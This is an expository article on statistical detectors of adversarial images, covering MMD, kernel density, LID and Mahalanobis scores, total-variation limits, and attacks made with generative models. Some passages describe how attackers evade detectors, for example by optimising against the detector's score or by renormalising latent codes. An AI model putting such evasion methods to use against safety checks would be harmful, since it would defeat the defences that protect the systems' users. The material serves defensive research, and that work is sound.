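# How detectors of adversarial images fare against natural-looking images made by generative models

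## Adversarial images and the detectors that look for them

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "stop sign". An adversarial image is one that someone chose or altered to make a classifier mislabel it, and that the classifier does mislabel. For example, a photograph of a stop sign is adversarial if someone has altered it so that a car's software labels it a speed limit sign while drivers still read it correctly. If the software makes the same mistake on an unaltered photograph that nobody chose for that purpose, the mistake is an ordinary error.

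Some defences try to make the classifier label adversarial images correctly. A detector only flags suspicious inputs and leaves the decision to a person or a slower check. Most detectors rely on the idea that adversarial images differ in measurable statistical ways from clean data, meaning ordinary images like those used to train and test the classifier. Researchers developed this idea largely on photographs with a faint pattern added. Attackers can also use generative models to produce whole images that look natural, and it is not obvious that the idea holds for them.

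### Perturbation attacks

In a perturbation attack, the attacker adds a small, bounded change to an existing image. Take a photograph of a cat and shift each pixel by at most a few brightness levels out of 256. People see the same cat, and the classifier may now return "dog". The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) finds such a change in one step:

$$x^* = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(x,y)\big)$$

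Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its true label and $J$ the loss, which measures how badly the classifier does. Every pixel moves up or down by the same amount $\varepsilon$, in whichever direction increases the loss. The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps of the same kind. The attack of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner (C&W) is slower and searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, write its objective as minimising $\|\delta\| + c\,f(x+\delta)$, where $\delta$ is the change, $f$ falls as the wrong label's score rises relative to the others, and $c$ sets the balance between keeping the change small and fooling the classifier.

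### Generators, and three ways to attack with one

A generator is a model that turns random numbers into images resembling its training data. One trained on a large collection of portraits will produce portraits of people who do not exist. More formally, Bauer and Bindschaedler (2021) explain in *Generative Models for Security* that the model estimates an unknown distribution from a sample of it and then draws new samples from the estimate. The list of numbers from which the generator makes one image is called the latent code, usually written $z$, and the image is $G(z)$. The same latent code gives the same portrait, and a small change to the code might turn the head or lengthen the hair.

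In a generative adversarial network (GAN), the generator trains against a second network, the discriminator, which learns to tell generated images from real ones. The "adversarial" in the name refers to that contest, not to adversarial images. A normalizing flow is a reversible network, so each image has exactly one latent code and the model can compute the image's probability density. A diffusion model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps.

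One way an attacker can use a generative model is to synthesise an image from scratch, with no source photograph. The attacker chooses a subject, such as a cat, and searches for a latent code that produces an image people would call a cat but the classifier labels as something else.

An image edited through a generator begins with a photograph. The attacker may find a latent code that reproduces the photograph, change the code slightly, and keep the resulting image. Alternatively, the attacker may pass the photograph through a generative model that redraws it with altered detail. For example, the hair in a holiday portrait might become a shade lighter and the classifier's label might change.

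A generated perturbation is a change that a trained network makes to a photograph in one pass. The attacked image is $x + g(x)$, where $x$ is the photograph, $g$ is the network, and some bound usually keeps $g(x)$ small. For example, the network might add a faint texture to a shop's product photo.

For detection, the important difference is how close the output lies to clean data. A photograph with a generated perturbation has more in common with FGSM's output than with a GAN portrait, because the method doesn't require the added pattern to resemble anything in clean data. An edited image keeps most of the content of a real photograph but includes any flaws the model introduces in redrawing it. An image synthesised from scratch can be no closer to clean data than the generator allows, and searching for an image that fools the classifier may lead to latent codes from which the generator makes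 poor pictures. A detector that catches generated perturbations may therefore miss edited portraits, and one that fails on good synthetic images may still work well against a crude texture.

Even if each generated image is close to real ones and passes inspection alone, a hundred of them together might look wrong. Bauer and Bindschaedler describe one way this can happen, mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces a few kinds of high-scoring image instead of the variety in its training data.

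### Scores, thresholds and two kinds of error

A detector computes a score for each image and flags the image if the score exceeds a threshold. The false positive rate is the share of clean images that it flags. The true positive rate is the share of adversarial images that it flags. Suppose a detector gives ten images these scores, with higher meaning more suspicious, and the threshold stands at 6.5:

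| Score | What the image is | Flagged? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | no |
| 2 | clean | no |
| 3 | clean | no |
| 4 | adversarial | no |
| 5 | clean | no |
| 6 | adversarial | no |
| 7 | adversarial | yes |
| 8 | clean | yes |
| 9 | adversarial | yes |
| 10 | adversarial | yes |

The detector flags one of five clean images (a false positive rate of 20%) and three of five adversarial images (a true positive rate of 60%). With the threshold at 3.5, it would catch all five adversarial images but wrongly flag two clean ones (40%). At 8.5, it would flag no clean images but catch only two adversarial ones.

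Researchers compare detectors without fixing a threshold by using the AUROC, the chance that a detector scores a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1. The five adversarial and five clean images make 25 pairs of one adversarial and one clean image. The adversarial image with score 4 outranks three clean ones, those with 6 and 7 outrank four each, and those with 9 and 10 outrank all five. The adversarial image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

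A detector with a good AUROC can still be useless, because anyone who runs it has to choose a threshold and accept the false positives that result. If one image in a thousand is adversarial and the false positive rate is 5%, the detector will raise about fifty false alarms per thousand images and catch at most one adversarial image.

The names of the rates also vary between fields. Papers on out-of-distribution detectors, which are meant to flag inputs unlike anything in the training data, often count clean images as the "positives". *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) does this. It reports a true negative rate of 90.9% at a true positive rate of 95% for a classifier of small photographs in a hundred classes, tested on scene photographs from another collection. If the scene photographs are the positives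 instead, the same result is a true positive rate of 90.9% at a false positive rate of 5%. The AUROC is the same either way.

### The claim that a difference must exist

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) give the boldest reason to expect statistical scores to work. In *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, they write that "by definition, adversarial examples must exhibit some statistical differences with the legitimate data" on which models perform well. They reason that a classifier trained on a finite set of images learns only an approximation to the real distribution of each class. An adversarial image of a cat is still an image of a cat, so it is consistent with the real distribution. If adversarial cats also followed the distribution that the classifier learned, the classifier would label them correctly. It mislabels them, so they must follow some other distribution,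 and a consistent test (one that finds any difference, given enough samples) will tell the two apart.

The conclusion of the reductio depends on having enough samples, but the argument doesn't establish how many images a test needs, and there are limits on what any test can detect. Grosse and colleagues therefore treat the claim that a bounded number is enough as a hypothesis to check by experiment. They acknowledge that they could check it only against attacks that already existed. All of those attacks altered an existing input.

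Their test compares two batches by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It needs a kernel $k(x,y)$, a function that is large when two images are similar; a common choice is the Gaussian kernel, which falls off with the squared distance between them. The squared MMD between distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the average similarity of two images from $P$, plus that of two images from $Q$, minus twice the average similarity of one from each. For a clean batch $X_1,\dots,X_n$ and a suspect batch $Y_1,\dots,Y_m$, the usual unbiased estimate, in the form given in *Regularized $f$-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026), is

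$$\widehat{\mathrm{MMD}}^2=\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq i'}k(X_i,X_{i'})+\frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{j\neq j'}k(Y_j,Y_{j'})-\frac{2}{nm}\sum_{i,j}k(X_i,Y_j)$$

If the batches come from the same source, images resemble each other as much across batches as within them, and the estimate is close to zero. Some kernels can also give zero for two different distributions. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) calls kernels without this defect "characteristic", and the Gaussian is one of them. To decide whether a value is too large to be due to chance, the tester pools the two batches, then repeatedly shuffles them into two new ones and recomputes the MMD. The tester counts the original value as a detection if it exceeds, say, 95% of the shuffled values.

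On MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, Grosse and colleagues needed 50 FGSM images for the test to succeed in all 200 trials. The FGSM change was heavy, at 0.275 per pixel on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The test needed 100 images for the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which alters around 20 pixels, and even 500 were not enough to detect an attack on a decision tree that changes about one pixel. The MMD between unmodified training and test digits was 0.105. The FGSM change raised it to 0.603, but blurring the digits raised it to 1.021. A large MMD is therefore evidence that the pictures have changed, but much weaker evidence that someone changed them to fool a classifier.

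Results on digits did not carry over to more complex images. In *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) reran the Gaussian-kernel test on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and it failed to detect adversarial images from six perturbation attacks. They attribute the failure to the kernel. When they computed similarity on the classifier's internal features instead of on pixels, and tuned the kernel to maximize the chance of detection, the test detected the difference. They also found that the shuffling step assumes independent images. An attacker who makes four adversarial images from one photograph breaks that assumption, which raises the test's false-alarm rate above its nominal level.

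### Scores for a single image

A batch test can reveal that an attack is under way, but it cannot identify which images are adversarial. To do that, most detectors use features, the numbers that a hidden layer of the classifier computes from an image. Images that the classifier treats alike have similar features, and there are often far fewer features than pixels.

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, use kernel density. If the classifier gives image $x$ the label $t$, the detector measures how crowded the neighbourhood of $x$ is with training images of class $t$:

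$$\hat K(x)=\sum_{x_i\in X_t}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x)-\phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

Here $X_t$ is the set of those training images, $\phi$ gives the features in the last hidden layer, and $\sigma$ sets how far the neighbourhood extends. An image labelled "dog" that lies far from every training image of a dog gets a low density, and the detector flags it. The method assumes that adversarial images lie off the data manifold, the thin surface of natural images within the space of possible pixel grids. This assumption excludes on-manifold errors, in which a classifier mislabels an image that is typical of clean data. Feinman and colleagues also expect density to work poorly on an image that is off the manifold but very near the surface of the class it imitates.

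For those cases they add an uncertainty score, which measures how much the classifier's output varies when random parts of the network are switched off. Together the two scores reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST and 0.855 on CIFAR-10 over five variants of perturbation attack. Uncertainty alone can mislead badly. One version of BIM keeps altering the image long after the label has flipped, and on CIFAR-10 only 4% of its images had higher uncertainty than the originals. Uncertainty therefore tends to rank these adversarial images as *less* suspicious than clean ones, which is what an AUROC below 0.5 means.

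Lee and colleagues measure distance to class means instead. They compute the average feature vector $\hat\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and one covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$, shared by all classes, that records how features vary around those averages. The score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

$$D(x)=\min_c\,\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^{\top}\hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$

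where $f(x)$ is the feature vector of $x$. Multiplying by $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$ discounts directions in which clean features vary a lot anyway and magnifies the quiet ones, so a small step in an unusual direction can count for more than a large step in a common one.

Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) concerns the shape of the neighbourhood and not how full it is. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, motivate it with a toy case in which a normal and an adversarial point have the same kernel density and the same number of neighbours, yet their LIDs are 1.53 and 4.36. Double the radius of a circle around a point on a line and it takes in twice as many evenly spread neighbours; on a plane it takes in four times as many, in ordinary space eight times. The growth rate thus reveals the dimension. If $F(r)$ is the probability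 that a random data point lies within distance $r$ of $x$, then

$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=\lim_{r\to0}\frac{r\,F'(r)}{F(r)},\qquad
\widehat{\mathrm{LID}}(x)=-\left(\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_i(x)}{r_k(x)}\right)^{-1}$$

The second formula estimates the first from the distances $r_1,\dots,r_k$ to the $k$ nearest neighbours. When all the neighbours are at nearly the same distance, the logarithms are close to zero and the estimate is high. Ma and colleagues took 20 neighbours from a batch of 100 clean images for both MNIST and CIFAR-10. They expect a perturbed image to have a high estimate because a perturbation can move an image in any direction in pixel space, while clean images lie on a surface of far fewer dimensions.

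The published figures for these scores are hard to line up. These are AUROCs on CIFAR-10 from two of the studies:

| Score | FGSM, Ma and colleagues | FGSM, Lee and colleagues | C&W, Ma and colleagues | C&W, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density with uncertainty | 0.704 | 0.812 | 0.938 | 0.559 |
| LID | 0.824 | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.822 |
| Mahalanobis | not tested | 0.999 | not tested | 0.958 |

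Ma and colleagues used a plain 12-layer network, Lee and colleagues used a 34-layer ResNet, and the two studies defined uncertainty differently. Even so, the drop from 0.938 to 0.559 for nominally the same kind of detector against the same attack suggests that the classifier and the attack's settings matter about as much as the choice of score. In both studies, the newly proposed score performed best.

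Researchers also disagree about which layer to use. Ma and colleagues found that LID distinguished adversarial images best in the last layers of their CIFAR-10 network. Lee and colleagues often got better results from early layers. Wang and colleagues also find features near the output less useful, because by that stage an image of a cat that the classifier mistakes for a dog has features much like a dog's.

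A common remedy is to compute the score at every layer and combine the scores with a small logistic regression. The regression must be trained on adversarial images, so the detector partly learns to recognise known attacks. When Lee and colleagues trained the regression only on FGSM images and tested it on DeepFool, another perturbation attack, AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.916 to 0.781 for the Mahalanobis detector and from 0.885 to 0.719 for LID. Detectors trained only on clean data avoid this dependence, which Wang and colleagues cite as an advantage of their own detector.

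### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything about the classifier, including its internal weights, and in stricter versions also knows everything about the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit images and read the classifier's answers. Wang and colleagues mostly assume a middle case, the grey box, in which the attacker knows the classifier fully but knows nothing about the detector. The AUROCs in the table above come from grey-box tests, with attacks designed to fool the classifier but not to get past the detector.

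An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the detector in order to evade it. The simplest kind adds the detector's score to the quantity that the attacker minimises, to find an image that the classifier gets wrong and the detector doesn't flag. Other attacks more directly match the statistics that the detector checks. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) bypassed ten detection methods, including kernel density, and concluded that properties researchers had believed intrinsic to adversarial images are not. Grosse and colleagues concede in a footnote that their approach is vulnerable to optimisation-based attacks.

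Ma and colleagues tried the same approach against LID, and the attack failed on 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images even in the variant that was easier for the attacker. This is weaker evidence for LID than it sounds, because the defenders ran the attack themselves and a different attack might have succeeded. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, soon found LID ineffective against adversarial images made on a different network and then transferred. This kind of attacker knows less than a white-box attacker, but that does not reliably make detection easier. Grosse and colleagues' detector, by contrast, had caught transferred images more readily than those made with full access.

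## Why an image from a realistic generator can pass a statistical test

If a generator reproduced the distribution of clean images exactly, a detector that sees one image at a time could only guess, because every picture would be as likely to come from the generator as from a camera. Real generators don't match that distribution exactly, and attackers select images that fool a classifier rather than submitting them at random. A detector can use both differences, but elementary probability limits how much they help.

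### A ceiling on every detector

Let $P$ be the distribution of clean images and $Q$ the distribution of the images that an attacker submits. With a fixed threshold, a detector flags every image in some set $A$, so its false positive rate is $P(A)$ and its true positive rate is $Q(A)$. The total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$ is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set:

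$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\max_A\big|Q(A)-P(A)\big|=1-\sum_x\min\{P(x),Q(x)\}$$

The detector's flagged set is one of the sets in this maximum. Therefore

$$\text{true positive rate}-\text{false positive rate}\;=\;Q(A)-P(A)\;\le\;\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)$$

The sum in the first formula is the overlap of the two distributions. Let $A$ contain every image that is more likely under $Q$ than under $P$, which makes $Q(A)-P(A)$ as large as possible. The smaller of the two probabilities is $P(x)$ inside $A$ and $Q(x)$ outside it, so adding up $Q(x)-\min\{P(x),Q(x)\}$ over all images gives $Q(A)-P(A)$. Since the $Q(x)$ add up to 1, this total is one minus the overlap.

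For example, suppose clean images are 40% cats, 30% dogs, 20% birds and 10% horses. A generator draws each animal perfectly but produces 30% cats, 30% dogs, 20% birds and 20% horses. The two distributions overlap by 90%, and the distance between them is 0.1. The best possible detector flags every horse, so it flags 20% of the generated images and 10% of the clean ones.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reach the same inequality from Le Cam's lemma, a standard result on the smallest total error of any test. They write about text, but the derivation holds for any kind of data. They also point out that a detector reaches the ceiling if it knows both distributions and flags whatever is more likely under $Q$. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) converts the inequality into a limit on the AUROC:

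$$\mathrm{AUROC}\le\tfrac12+\mathrm{TV}-\tfrac12\mathrm{TV}^2$$

If the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and attack images is 0.1, no detector can have an AUROC above 0.595. Catching 90% of attacks while flagging 1% of clean images is possible only if the distance is at least 0.89.

No score can separate generated images from clean ones better than the overlap between their distributions allows. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) explains that this overlap is a property of the data, not the classifier, and that a cruder score may lose some of the separation but cannot create any. Kernel density, LID and the Mahalanobis distance all reduce an image to a single number, so they can do no better than the full image allows, and they usually do worse. Schnell also warns that human writing has no single distribution, and the same is true of clean images. A shop's product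 photographs and the frames from a car's camera are both clean data for the systems that receive them, and a generator's images can be close to one and far from the other.

### What a batch adds

A defender who can collect $n$ images from one source can compare whole batches, so the relevant distance is between the batch distributions $P^{\otimes n}$ and $Q^{\otimes n}$. Chakraborty and colleagues show that this distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as $n$ grows if the images are independent and $P$ and $Q$ differ at all.

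The number of images a defender needs depends on how the two image distributions differ. If the total variation distance between them is $\delta$ for one image, it is at most $n\delta$ for $n$ images. Kontorovich (2024), in *On the tensorization of the variational distance*, proved that it is also at least $\sqrt{n}\,\delta$, up to a constant factor, until it nears its maximum of 1. *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (2026) notes that both extremes occur, even when every image in the batch has the same distribution.

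Two portrait generators, each at a distance of 0.01 from clean portraits, show the extremes of how many images a test can need. The first gives one person in a hundred an ear that no camera could have recorded, and is otherwise perfect. A batch of 100 of its portraits contains at least one such ear with probability 0.63, and a batch of 300 with probability 0.95. The second makes 51% of its people face left, where clean portraits have 50%. The distance is only about 0.08 for batches of 100 portraits, and only about 0.68 even for batches of 10,000. Chakraborty and colleagues say a test needs on the order of $1/\delta^2$ images, which fits the second generator but is far too many for the first.

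An attacker has some control over how much evidence a batch gives the defender. If only a tenth of the images come from the attacker, the distance per image falls to a tenth. Schnell observes that extra evidence never makes the best possible detector worse, but may not improve it. Extra images help less when they aren't independent, so ten portraits from nearly the same latent code give the defender little more evidence than one.

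### Selection changes the distribution

Now suppose that the generator is perfect, so that its images follow $P$ exactly. The attacker draws images from it, submits them to the classifier, and keeps only those that the classifier gets wrong. Let $W$ be the set of images that the classifier mislabels and let $e=P(W)$ be their share of all samples. The kept images have the distribution

$$Q(x)=\begin{cases}P(x)/e & \text{if } x\in W\\[2pt] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

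$Q$ exceeds $P$ on $W$ and nowhere else, so $W$ is the set with the largest gap. All of the kept images lie in $W$ and a share $e$ of the clean ones do, which gives

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=Q(W)-P(W)=1-e$$

*Lecture Note on LCSSX's Lower Bounds for Non-Adaptive Distribution-free Property Testing* (2020) lists the relation between a distribution and its restriction to an event among lemmas that are "well known and easy to prove".

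With $e=1\%$, the distance is 0.99, so a detector could in principle catch every attack while flagging 1% of clean images, even though the generator is perfect. The claim of Grosse and colleagues that adversarial images must differ statistically from legitimate data holds here too.

The detector would have to flag $W$ itself, the set of images that the classifier gets wrong. In a task with two classes, a defender who could recognise those images could reverse the classifier's answer on them and have a flawless classifier. With more classes, the defender would still know every case in which the classifier fails, but defenders use detectors because they lack this knowledge.

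For a detector that flags some other set $A$, the definition of conditional probability gives

$$\text{true positive rate}=P(A\mid W)=\text{false positive rate}\times\frac{P(W\mid A)}{e}$$

The fraction compares the classifier's error rate on flagged images with its error rate overall. If the detector's score is independent of the classifier's mistakes, the two rates are equal, so the fraction is 1 and the detector flags attacks as often as clean images. Its AUROC is then 0.5, and using larger batches doesn't improve detection.

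Some detector scores correlate with the classifier's mistakes. For example, a classifier may well err more often on blurred or oddly framed photographs. Suppose that a detector flags 5% of clean images, and that the classifier is wrong on 8% of those but only 1% of clean images overall. The detector then flags 40% of the classifier's ordinary mistakes. It also catches 40% of the attacks, because the generated images kept for fooling the classifier have the same distribution as those mistakes. The detector therefore helps predict errors, but it cannot distinguish attacks from ordinary mistakes.

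A person who looks at the images has better evidence than the detector because they can see the correct label, which the detector lacks. If they find that all five images from one sender are mislabelled, chance is a poor explanation, because five independent clean images would all be mislabelled only about once in ten billion times.

### Evidence for mistakes on typical images

The argument depends on classifiers making mistakes on images typical of clean data. Such mistakes are hard to verify because nobody can write down the distribution of photographs. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first circulated as *Adversarial Spheres*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem by using artificial data with a known distribution. Each data point lies in 500-dimensional space, either on a sphere of radius 1 or on a surrounding sphere of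 radius 1.3, and a classifier has to tell which sphere the point is on.

They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on another 20 million test points. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps that increase the classifier's loss and pulls the point back into an allowed region after each one. Here the allowed region was the sphere the point started on, so its true class could not change. The attack still found errors on the spheres. On the inner sphere, the nearest error it found was on average 0.18 from a random starting point. Among 10,000 random points on that sphere, the closest two were 1.25 apart.

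Gilmer and colleagues also proved that such errors have to be close by. If a classifier mislabels a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere in $n$ dimensions, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most about

$$\frac{\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)}{\sqrt n}$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations of the normal curve. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is about 0.10. At one error in ten million it is still only about 0.23.

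Every point on a sphere is as probable as every other, so no measure of typicality can single out the errors. The paper says there is "no hope of finding some identifying characteristic of an adversarial example" for this dataset. A defender could catch every mistake by measuring each point's distance from the centre and comparing it with the predicted class, but that test would itself be a perfect classifier.

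The classifier's mistakes are avoidable. Gilmer and colleagues trained a simpler network, whose hidden units square their inputs, on an unlimited supply of points and obtained a perfect classifier. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) argues that its method of deriving features from the distances between data points gives a near-perfect classifier from a modest number of points. The original plots suggested that the network had overfitted in places, so *Bayesian Adversarial Spheres* (2018) considers Bayesian methods, which can express uncertainty where the data leave the answer open. A detector based on such a method would have a score related to the classifier's mistakes, as the selection argument requires.

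The theorem does not carry over directly to pictures. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues constructed a hypothetical set of errors that covers 1% of the digits yet lies at an average distance of 6.59 from them. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had its nearest errors at a distance of 1.3. The geometry of the digits therefore does not force errors to be this close to typical images, and a better classifier could make as many errors but further away.

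Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, looked for on-manifold errors in images. One of their datasets consists of the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts, which a program shifts, scales, shears and rotates at random. Because they knew the program, they could take any picture and find the closest image the program could draw. When a perturbation attack had altered a letter, the closest image was almost always the original letter. The attack had therefore moved the image off the manifold in a nearly perpendicular direction, which is the behavior that detectors based on the manifold assumption rely on.

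Stutz and colleagues then changed the program's settings, instead of the pixels, to search the images it can draw, and found letters that the classifier got wrong. These were significantly harder to find than ordinary adversarial images. When they increased the number of training images from 250 to 40,000, the classifier's test error and the success rate of this search both fell, while the success rate of the perturbation attack barely changed. They conclude that on-manifold errors are ordinary failures to generalise, as the selection argument also implies.

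For real pictures, they had to approximate the manifold with generators. Under their definition, an image counts as an on-manifold error only if the original label is still the most probable one for it, which excludes a five that has turned into a six. To enforce this, they trained a separate generator for each class and changed each number in the latent code by at most 0.3. This guarantee depends on the quality of the generators. Some of the generated letters were misshapen, and most of the celebrity portraits were not very realistic. The evidence is therefore strongest for the synthetic letters.

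Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*, made the same kind of attack on larger problems, including ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes. They compared PGD on pixels with PGD on latent codes. These are the accuracies of classifiers with ordinary training and of classifiers trained on images that PGD had perturbed:

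| Data | Training | Clean images | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ordinary | 98.82% | 3.92% | 10.74% |
| MNIST | on perturbed images | 98.73% | 95.51% | 15.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| CIFAR-10 | on perturbed images | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| ImageNet | ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
| ImageNet | on perturbed images | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |

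Xiao and colleagues write that on-manifold attacks succeed more often than others against both ordinary classifiers and those trained on perturbed images. Their results support this for the classifiers trained on perturbed images and for the ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier, but the pixel attack did slightly more damage to the ordinary MNIST and ImageNet classifiers. The attacks are hard to compare because a limit of 8/255 on each pixel and a limit of 0.1 on a latent code have no common unit, and the latent attack can change a picture a great deal. The results show more clearly that training against perturbations gives little protection against changes made through a generator.

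A second experiment used small changes confined to certain directions in pixel space. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier was right 12% of the time when the attack could use only the 500 directions in which the training images of a class vary most, and 22% of the time when it could use only the 500 in which they vary least. The directions of most variation only roughly approximate the manifold, though, since a mixture of them need not look like a photograph. These experiments measured how often classifiers fail, but not how many of the images a detector would flag.

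### Typical image or typical member of its class

A detector can test whether an image resembles clean data in general or clean images of the class the classifier assigned. An on-manifold error can pass the first test and fail the second. For example, a sharp, ordinary photograph of a cat that the classifier labels "dog" resembles clean images in general but not clean images of dogs.

Imagine that a detector measures a single feature, which for cats has a mean of 3 and for dogs a mean of 8, with a standard deviation of 1 for both. A photograph with the value 3.5 is unremarkable among pictures of pets. If its label is "dog", it lies 4.5 standard deviations from where it should be. In general, the density of all clean images is a weighted sum over the classes,

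$$p(x)=\sum_k \pi_k\,p(x\mid k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of class $k$. The sum is large if any one term is large. A test of $p(x)$, such as a likelihood test under a single model of all clean images, lets the cat through because the term for cats is large. A test of $p(x\mid\text{dog})$ looks only at the term that is small.

Kernel density is the only familiar score that compares an image with its predicted class. It makes the comparison in the last hidden layer, where the features of a cat misclassified as a dog already resemble a dog's. LID ignores classes. The Mahalanobis score measures the distance to the nearest class, even if that isn't the predicted one, so a misclassified cat gets a low score if its features lie near the average for cats.

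Wang and colleagues train a GAN that uses class labels. Its discriminator gives one probability that an image comes from the training data and another that it belongs to the class the classifier predicted. Its generator tries to redraw the image as a member of that class. If the classifier has labelled a six as a seven, the generator produces the closest seven it can, and the large remaining difference counts as evidence of an attack. Wang and colleagues found that GANs without class labels were poor at detecting perturbation attacks, because the discriminator often fails to detect a faint pattern and the pattern hardly affects how well the generator can redraw the image. An image synthesised from scratch by a good generator has no such pattern, so the comparison with the predicted class is likely to matter more.

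A model of each class is also a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability that $x$ belongs to the predicted class $\hat c$ is $\pi_{\hat c}\,p(x\mid\hat c)/p(x)$, so a test that uses such a model checks the first classifier's label against a second classifier. It succeeds when the second classifier is right and the first is wrong. Two classifiers trained on the same photographs may well share some mistakes, and an attacker who knows about the second can look for images that both misclassify. The test also flags photographs that only the second classifier gets wrong, which adds false positives if it is the weaker of the two.

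### The trace of a search

If a fraction $e$ of generated images fool the classifier, an attacker drawing images at random needs $1/e$ attempts on average to find one, which is 100 when $e=1\%$ and 100,000 when $e=0.001\%$. The attacker can save effort by starting from one latent code and shifting it until the classifier's label changes, but the shifted codes may no longer follow the generator's usual input distribution.

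A normalizing flow for CIFAR-10, the type of model inside which the AdvFlow attack searches, has 3,072 latent dimensions, one for each colour value in an image of 32 by 32 pixels. Suppose that each coordinate of the code $z$ is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and variance 1. The square of such a variable has mean 1 and variance 2, a fact that Gilmer and colleagues also use in estimating error rates on their spheres. The squared norm of the code, which is the sum of all 3,072 squares, therefore has

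$$\text{mean }3072,\qquad \text{variance }2\times3072=6144,\qquad \text{standard deviation }\approx78.4$$

Codes in this many dimensions typically lie in a thin shell. The all-zero code has the highest density, but its squared norm is 39 standard deviations below the mean. A test that flags only low-likelihood images would therefore miss it, but a typicality test would flag it.

Now let the attacker add to each coordinate an independent shift with mean 0 and variance $v$. The cross terms average out to zero and the expected squared norm rises by $3072v$. If the shifts are also normal and the detector flags the 5% of clean codes with the largest norms, then:

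| Variance of the shifts | Rise in the squared norm | In standard deviations | True positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 307 | 3.9 | 98% |
| 0.01 | 31 | 0.4 | 11% |

A variance of 0.1 corresponds to shifts of about 0.3 in coordinates whose typical size is 1, and a variance of 0.01 to shifts of about 0.1. The detector easily catches the larger shifts but mostly misses the smaller ones, which are a third of the size. No other test of a single code does better for shifts of this form, because the two distributions differ only in scale and the norm contains all the information about scale. The smaller shifts can still be detected in a batch, because the average squared norm of 100 codes has a standard deviation of only 7.8, so a rise of 31 is again 3.9 standard deviations.

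These figures hold only if the shifts are independent of the code and of each other. An attacker who knows about the test can rescale the code to its original norm after every step, just as Gilmer and colleagues returned their points to the sphere, and testing the norm will then not detect the attack. The defender would have to look for other traces, such as shifts that favour the same directions in many images. The defender also has to recover the code. A normalizing flow can recover its own code for an image exactly, but if the attacker used a different generator, a simple shift in the attacker's codes may look quite different in the defender's.

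### Tramèr's reduction for bounded perturbations

Detectors are also limited by the difficulty of classification. In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Tramèr (2021) proved that, for bounded perturbations and with unlimited computing time, detecting an adversarial image has at most a factor-of-two advantage over labeling it correctly, measured by the size of the perturbation. Many researchers had assumed that detection was the easier task.

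Suppose that a classifier with a detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ on an image $x$. That means that it labels $x$ correctly without flagging it, and that it either flags or correctly labels every image within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. Tramèr turns it into a classifier that never has to flag anything and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$. Given a suspect image $\hat x$, the new classifier works as follows:

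1. If the detector accepts $\hat x$, return its label.
2. If the detector flags $\hat x$, search all images within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat x$ for one that the detector accepts, and return the label of that image.

If $\hat x$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of the original $x$, the search will succeed, because $x$ is in range and the detector accepts it. If the search finds another image $x'$ instead, $x'$ is within $\varepsilon/2+\varepsilon/2=\varepsilon$ of $x$ by the triangle inequality. The detector accepts only correctly labelled images at that distance, so the label is right in either case. By the same principle, an error-correcting code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

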